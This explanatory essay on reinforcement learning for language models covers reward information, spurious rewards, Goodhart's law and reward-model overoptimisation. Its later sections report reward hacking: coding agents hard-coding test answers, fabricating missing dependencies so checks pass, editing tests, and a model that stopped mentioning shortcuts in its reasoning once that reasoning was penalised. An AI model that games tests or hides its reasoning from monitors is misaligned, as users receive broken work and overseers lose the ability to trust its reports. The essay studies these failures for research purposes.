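A score of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, and usually less. Each score carries 0.47 bits on average if a model succeeds one time in ten, and 0.08 bits if it succeeds one time in a hundred.

An example answer can carry far more information than a reward. If a worked solution has 300 tokens, and the model would have given each a probability of one half, the solution carries 300 bits, though many of them concern wording that has nothing to do with the mathematics. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model copying examples has to learn the wording along with the method, whereas a reward gives less information but nearly all of it is relevant.

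They tested this by limiting how much training could change a model with 7.6 billion weights. Training adjusted only 13 numbers, each of which shifted many weights together in directions fixed beforehand. The 13 numbers take up 208 bits, about one and a half times as many as the weasel phrase. The model made three passes through 7,500 school word problems, producing four answers to each problem on every pass. The reward for these 90,000 attempts supplied at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

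Reward training that changed only 13 adjustable numbers raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to copy example answers reached only 83%. The 76% starting figure is doubtful, because a table in the same paper gives the untrained model 88.2% on this test, which would leave a gain of only about three points. The results on harder material are more convincing. After reward training on difficult problems, the model's average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 adjustable numbers, and to 55.2% when all the weights could change.

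A mathematics course contains far more than 208 bits of information, so most of the skill behind that ten-point gain must already have been in the starting model. The training made the model use that skill more reliably.

When a model lacks the relevant skill, training on examples can be much faster than training on a reward. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built a set of artificial problems about diagnosing failed AI training runs. On the hard problems, 1,200 example answers brought a model to a score of 0.785 out of 1. Fifteen steps of reinforcement learning without the examples raised the score only from 0.311 to 0.314. Sixty steps of reinforcement learning after the examples added 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of problem, too little to distinguish from chance. These runs were short, so they show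 that learning from the reward was slow here but don't rule out that it could eventually have worked.

### Could the base model do it already?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared trained models with their base models by giving both many tries at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Sampling a base model repeatedly is single-step selection, while reinforcement learning is cumulative, so the study in effect repeats Dawkins's comparison with a base model that guesses much better than a monkey typing at random.

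Models trained on a fixed reward did better on the first try, but the base models, surprisingly, overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 tries. During another training run, the first-try score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

A made-up case shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one try. Given 256 tries at each, it will solve about 92 of them. If training raises its chance to 90% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, its first-try score goes from 1% to 45%, but it can now solve only 50 problems.

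With that many tries, a model might also be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school problems that the base model seldom solved, and for five of six AIME problems, leaving out an ambiguous case. The pattern also held in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes all the tests. They also claim that the trained models' solutions were already typical of the base models, but the evidence for this is weaker, since it rests partly on 16 answers to each of two problems.

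*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of eight answers will contain no correct one 92% of the time, so the model can settle on a wrong approach before a correct answer turns up in training. A weasel program with too few offspring has a similar difficulty near the end of a run.

Training raised the first-try score of Zhang and colleagues' model on the AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find which changes accounted for the gain, they let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This affected only 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", and changing nothing else, recovered 35%.

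Four per cent is still roughly 250 tokens in an answer of average length, and each one affects what the base model writes next. Using the base model's own preferred tokens at such points, after the same opening word, gave only 14.7%. So the trained model had learned something about which tokens to choose there, even though the base model could write most of the answer.

### Rewards that carry no information

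If the starting model supplies most of the skill, a bad reward might still improve it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. It began with 49.4% on a standard set of 500 problems. They trained copies of it with five different rewards:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
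| The model's own most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Much of the gain seems to have come from a method the model already used. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and then predicted the output, since it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training raised the share with code to 90% or more, even when the reward was random. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of a Llama model, which did not usually use this method, from 36.8% to 15.2%.

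Random and wrong rewards mostly failed on the Llama and OLMo model families. Even for the Qwen model, correct rewards had a clear advantage on contest problems written after its training data ended. The other rewards changed its score on those problems by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In the revised abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that such gains may not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

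Researchers still disagree about why rewarding answers by coin toss helps. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a limit on how far one training step can change the model, which they think favours what the model already does often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes evidence that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the test problems, and a Llama model only 3.8%. A third explanation, from *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), is that more accurate models suffer less from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers that a coin toss could reward.

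*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for separating the sources. It used versions of an OLMo model saved at different points in its original training, and newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. At early points, correct rewards raised the score by only 0.4 points on average. Near the end of the main stage, they raised it by 79.5 points, from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. The model and the type of problem were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the reward. Shortly afterwards, when training had moved on to more carefully chosen text, random rewards alone added 26.8 points on average, though half of the runs accounted for most of that gain. At some later points, random rewards lowered the score.

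To isolate the effect of the starting model, Mao and colleagues trained two of these versions on the same answers with the same random scores. The earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. The later version's extra gain must have depended on what was already in its weights.

The researchers also replaced the problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no recorded score went above 23%. So even a task with no content can raise the score, by prompting the model to behave as it does in mathematics. But the 68.5% overstates the effect, because the researchers needed the correct answers to pick the best run, and choosing one run out of 32 can supply up to 5 bits of information.

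### Beyond the base model's reach

None of this proves that reinforcement learning can only bring out existing skills. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, so they knew everything it had seen. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens, and the harder problems could not be solved within that limit by applying one rule per step. The reward depended only on the format of the steps and the final letter.

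The model learned to combine rules. If one rule turns AE into C and another turns BC into A, the model could go straight from BAE to A. Neither the steps in its earlier training nor the reward included such shortcuts. With 1,024 tries per problem, the base model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries. A similar experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits gave the same kind of result.

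Cumulative selection did here what single-step selection could not, at least within any number of tries the researchers could have run. The mix of tasks probably made this possible. Sixty per cent of the training problems were easy enough to solve one rule at a time, so the model could earn rewards from the beginning and learn shortcuts that later helped with harder problems. A pass-or-fail reward gives no partial credit within a problem, but a range of problems from easy to hard can have a similar effect. The model also needed suitable original training, because the shortcuts depended on how that training had organised the simple rules.

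A few examples can fill a gap in such a ladder. Cai and colleagues gave five models 20 worked solutions from a teacher model before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, choosing problems at the edge of what each model could do. The share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The reward can't explain all of that improvement, because the teacher's solutions brought in methods from outside.

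Scale and timing may explain some of the conflict with Yue and colleagues, whose models had at most 32 billion weights. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion. They report that it became able to solve more problems in an early "discovery" phase, then became more reliable at solving them in a long "sharpening" phase. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that learning hard problems can extend the range of problems a model can solve but makes it forget some easy ones, so the total number solved may hide the gain. It also finds that a model's internal representations hardly change during training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how models represent errors in arithmetic.

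The critics' suspicion that the answer was there from the start therefore fairly describes many of these results, where the answer came from human text, but it does not hold in general. In the string-rewriting experiment, the researchers supplied the simple rules, a check on the last letter and a set of problems well graded by difficulty, but not the shortcuts, which the model learned in training.

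### Is the reward the model's goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues against the common claim that a model trained by reinforcement learning "wants" reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward with the task undone to doing the task without reward. An agent trained to fetch pizza would be a reward optimizer if it chose the reward signal over the pizza.

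Turner argues that reward acts on a model by changing its weights. Training strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded answer, and these need not include any thought about reward. A model rewarded for solving an equation correctly becomes better at solving equations, but it need not care about the score, just as a dog trained with biscuits need not think of biscuits whenever it sits.

The weasel program illustrates part of this. Selection by match count produced `MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL`, but the rule for counting matches and the goal of reaching the phrase are in the program, not in the string. Because strings can't have goals of any kind, the example can't settle what goals a capable model might develop.

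*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some programs choose each action by predicting how much reward it will bring, so they clearly pursue reward. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model's tendencies directly, as in the steps above. Part of the disagreement is about words. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a state that an agent acts to bring about from a measure of success used to train it. Once training stops, the measure no longer changes the agent, which keeps acting on what it has learned.

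Turner is right that reward does not automatically become a goal, but his argument doesn't rule out that it could. If a model reasoned about how the scorer worked and scored higher as a result, training would strengthen that reasoning too.

In either case, the reward is a poor guide to what the finished model will do. The weasel program's end point can be predicted from its scoring function, because only one string scores 28. But many different settings of a model's weights can earn full marks on the same training problems and behave differently elsewhere. The run on school problems supplied at most 90,000 bits of reward, while the model's 7.6 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up about 120 billion bits. Whatever the reward doesn't determine depends on the starting model, the tasks and chance.

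A rule that rewards answers in boxes unexpectedly raised the number of answers containing Python code from 325 to 466 out of 500. Other effects could matter more. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes models that learned the intended strategy for their training problems but fell back on a brittle one when the problems were unfamiliar. Their training scores could not have revealed this, because the intended strategy was working on the training problems.

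## What happens when the fixed target is not quite what was wanted?

The weasel program's scoring function decides where the search ends, as its critics point out, so a mistake in the function carries over into the result. Most useful scores are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what someone wants. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How much harm a proxy does depends on the kind of mistake in it, as two made-up variants of the weasel program illustrate.

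### A misspelt phrase

Suppose Dawkins had typed METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEEVIL as the target by mistake. The program would reach that phrase as quickly as any other and give it a perfect score of 28. WEEVIL differs from WEASEL in three letters, so the number of characters matching the phrase Dawkins wanted would rise to 25 and stay there however long the program ran.

At the other three places, selection would remove the right letters. If a copy of the finished string changed the second E of WEEVIL to an A, its score would drop from 28 to 27. In a large enough batch, other copies would still be perfect, so the copy with the A wouldn't be selected. An A that happened to be there in the random starting string wouldn't last either, because it would add nothing to the score and an E would eventually replace it.

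*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) mentions a real incident of this kind, in which corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules from a system.

### A bonus for the letter W

In the other variant, the stored phrase is correct but the scoring rule is faulty. A correct letter earns 1 point, and a W anywhere earns 2. The program starts with a string that has no correct letters and no Ws. It redraws one randomly chosen character at a time and keeps the change only if the score goes up.

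There are 28 positions and 27 characters, so each try has a 1 in 756 chance of putting a W in a given position, and the same chance of putting the right letter there. The chance x that a given position has never drawn a W starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the tries go on.

At 27 of the positions, the right letter is something other than W. Such a position is correct if it has drawn its right letter at some point but has never drawn a W, which would have replaced the right letter for good. The chance that it has drawn no W is x, and the chance that it has drawn neither a W nor the right letter is almost exactly x². Its chance of being correct is therefore x − x². The remaining position, the W of WEASEL, is correct as soon as it draws a W, which has a chance of 1 − x. The expected true match count is

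27(x − x²) + (1 − x)

| Tries | x | Expected number of Ws | Expected score | Expected true match count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 8 | 21 | 5.7 |
| 550 | 0.48 | 14 | 36 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 21 | 46 | 6.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.07 | 26 | 54 | 2.7 |
| 3,000 | 0.02 | 27 | 55 | 1.5 |

The true count peaks at about 7 of 28 and then falls towards 1 as the string fills with Ws. The score keeps rising to 56, so the problem can't be seen from the score alone. Dawkins's phrase, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, would score only 29. The average string passes that score after about 390 tries, and from then on the program would reject the phrase if it were offered.

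Early on, nearly every position is wrong, so most improvements are harmless and many add a right letter. Later, more and more of the available improvements replace a right letter with a W. The true count starts to fall when right letters outnumber wrong letters other than W, which happens when x is close to one half.

The WEEVIL program levels off because its target is wrong in only three places. At the other 25, the score rewards the correct letter, so raising the score never means losing a correct letter there. The bonus for W, by contrast, applies at every place and is larger than the reward for a correct letter, so raising the score can mean replacing correct letters with Ws.

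### Over-optimised reward models

The score used to train a language model can have a fault like the bonus for W. Tasks such as summarising an article have no answer key, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer. They then train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, and use its predictions to score the language model's answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

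Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model is optimised too far against a reward model. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used its preference labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. Then they optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

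They tracked how far the answers had moved from those of the original model with a standard measure, the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer with the same probability. If d is its square root, the gold score under best-of-n is close to

d(α − βd)

α sets the early gain and β sets the later damage. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after trying values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller β, so they did less damage.

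Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in the true score to answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may score a very long answer highly even when a short one would be better. Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, optimisation partly selects answers whose noise happened to be high, but the true score still doesn't fall on average. When the noise varies as much as the true score, half of the apparent gain is real.

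*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a generally sensible proxy can favour a bad answer. Three possible answers have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes quality with an irrelevant feature and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. Suppose that answer turns up only once in a hundred tries, and the other two equally often. A single try then gives an average quality of about 0.75. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score from five tries raises the average to 0.87, but picking from a hundred lowers it to 0.58, because a hundred tries will probably include the rare bad answer.

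Newer scoring methods have the same problem. Developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "well-organized", and have a language model judge whether each answer meets them. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics with a weaker judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded answers to a separate set of questions. In the main medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

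Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary. The summary satisfies the "well-organized" criterion whatever the answer contains, much as a W earns points in every position. The stronger judge is also a language model and could be wrong, but being stricter by a fixed amount would not explain why its scores fell as the weaker judge's rose.

The decline can also start almost at once. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 held-out questions. It went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on only four. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% after 15 of the 476 training steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45.

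The rise and fall of the bonus-letter program is only one possible pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists others that researchers have described, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation even in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

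### Passing the tests without doing the task

Software tests don't rely on a guess about anyone's taste, but they can check only a limited number of cases. A model that raises its score without doing the intended task is reward hacking. AlphaEvolve did this when it crowded a polygon's corners together to satisfy lax scoring rules.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise programs, on 30 tasks ranging from a small data reader to an operating-system kernel. The written instructions required features to work in combination, but the agents could see only tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the combinations. For example, the visible tests for a database covered joining tables and grouping results one at a time, while a hidden test might need both in a single query.

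The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. For one agent, Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program length, though the relationship was loose. In the most blatant case, an agent that was asked to write a compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, instead wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs, so its program contained the answers in the same sense that Dawkins's critics complained about.

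Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent may build each feature honestly but fail to make the features work together, which is an ordinary engineering mistake. The user gets a broken program either way, but better engineering would fix that mistake and might not fix the lookup table.

More capable models had smaller gaps, probably because they were better at the real task. The bonus-letter program behaves similarly. If right letters were ten times as easy to find as Ws, the true count would peak at about 20 instead of 7. It would still fall to 1 in the end, because the bonus would still add more to the score.

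*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to set up existing software. When a component was missing, some agents made a replacement, and the checks passed. Telling agents not to do this made it less common but didn't stop it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Anyone who reads the code of the altered weasel programs can spot the word WEEVIL or the bonus for W. A reward model may have billions of weights, and no single weight is a bonus for long answers, so developers often discover such a flaw only after a model has exploited it. Rubrics and tests are easier to inspect because people can read every line, but the fault is often something missing, such as a test that combines two features.

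The altered programs also have a true match count. In real training, nobody has a perfect measure of what they want, or they would train on that instead. The gold judges in these experiments are stand-ins, and so are people's stated preferences. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Another difference is that a coding agent can sometimes find out how it is scored, while a string of letters can't. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems for studying reward hacking, the agent can open and edit every file in its folder, including the test cases and the script that runs them. It could copy the expected answers or change the tests, whether or not reward is its goal. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might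 not hold for models that could.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop before the true score falls, which limits the damage but doesn't correct the fault. In the bonus-letter program, the best time to stop is after about 550 tries, but the program's score doesn't show this, and even then the string has only about 7 correct letters.

Selection toward a slightly wrong target can still work well. Yang and colleagues' ordinary science run peaked at 67.5%, but averaged 50.4% over the last 200 of its 600 steps. Stopping at the peak would have saved 17 points. That figure slightly overstates the benefit of stopping there, because the peak is the best of about 30 measurements and is partly luck. Finding the peak also required the stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

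Developers often limit the KL divergence instead, by subtracting a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had much the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given divergence, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings. Such a penalty would probably have taken effect too late for the legal model, whose accuracy was already falling when the divergence was below 0.01.

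How far it is worth going depends on how much the proxy has learned about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, in a simplified model, that the average true gain can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ measures how much the quality of answers varies, K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new question. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit. A small K misses possible improvements. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons cannot support more improvement, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. They therefore recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of M.

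The formula gives a ceiling on the true score but doesn't predict how steeply the score falls if a developer goes too far. It also implies that the returns from extra data diminish quickly. If the ceiling grows as the square root of log M, doubling the ceiling reached with a thousand comparisons takes about a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested this using a large reward model in place of the humans and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold scores followed the predicted curve closely, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

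### Changing the reward

If Dawkins noticed the word WEEVIL and corrected it, the program would need fewer than 40 more generations, on average, to replace the three wrong letters. A developer can do something similar by collecting new human judgements on the model's latest answers and retraining the reward model on them. The new data covers the unusual answers training has started to produce.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If developers split the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

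d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, is the gain from updating. Updating reduces the damage from unfamiliar answers but not from ordinary noise, which affects α. If the developers may also go further in total, the formula implies that four rounds could achieve four times the peak of one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this can't continue indefinitely. They derived the result by assuming that every round follows the same curve, and did not test it by running the rounds.

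Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler change, ignoring a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step so that no criterion counted toward the reward every time. When they dropped about half of the criteria, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 in the ordinary run, and the peak was only about two points higher. Over the last 200 steps, the run with dropped criteria averaged 57.4%. That was better than the ordinary run but ten points below the ordinary run's peak, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have helped more.

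One limitation is that rubrics contain overlapping criteria. If three criteria all reward a clear layout, dropping each with a probability of one half removes that incentive only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together. But the method can't add a missing criterion. In the bonus-letter program, switching the scoring of random positions off and on would delay the Ws without reducing their scoring advantage.

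*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists further ways to improve a proxy, such as combining several reward models. Combining models is most likely to help when they make different mistakes. If they all overrate long answers, their average will too.

### Checks that training cannot reach

A held-out check is a test that plays no part in the reward. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* exposed failures that the visible tests had missed, and *EvilGenie* sets aside up to ten test cases per problem without telling the agent. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents more steps to revise their programs, the gap between visible and hidden test results did not reliably shrink and sometimes grew.

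Developers can use such a check to decide when to stop, as long as they don't train on it. Choosing one of 30 saved versions of a model passes on at most 4.9 bits of information about the check, which is very little to exploit. Using the check as a reward at every step would pass on far more and make it another target.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google where this happened by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In a small training run, not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly covered the written reasoning too.

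Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, judged by hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

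In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Anyone relying on the reasoning alone would have thought the model was improving. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

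Held-out checks also have gaps. A hidden test written by the same people as the visible tests may omit the same cases, and passing it shows only that the program works in the cases it covers.

### When a fixed proxy is good enough

An inaccurate proxy can still be useful. If a W earned half a point in the bonus-letter program instead of two, correct letters would replace the Ws and the program would finish the phrase. If a W earned exactly one point, whichever letter arrived first would stay, and the number of correct letters would level off at about 14 or 15. The error is ruinous only when a wrong letter scores higher than the right one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a simpler case, a proxy that adds the same constant to every score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm.

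Noisy preferences can be good enough too. When Aouad and colleagues made their simulated judge less consistent, changing about a third of its 300,000 choices, the best gold scores still rose with more data in much the same way. Imperfect reward models have also been very useful in practice. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites a 2022 result in which people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with human feedback, to those of a model more than a hundred times as large without comparable training.

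This reassurance has a theoretical limit. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and others that, under a natural definition, a useful proxy is impossible to hack only if it ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true reward. Few real proxies could meet that standard. A developer can instead accept an imperfect proxy and either limit how hard the model optimises or make sure that the remaining errors are small and confined. The bonus-letter program needs the first approach, because it is worth running for only about 550 tries. The second is enough for the WEEVIL program, which can run indefinitely if three wrong letters out of 28 are acceptable.
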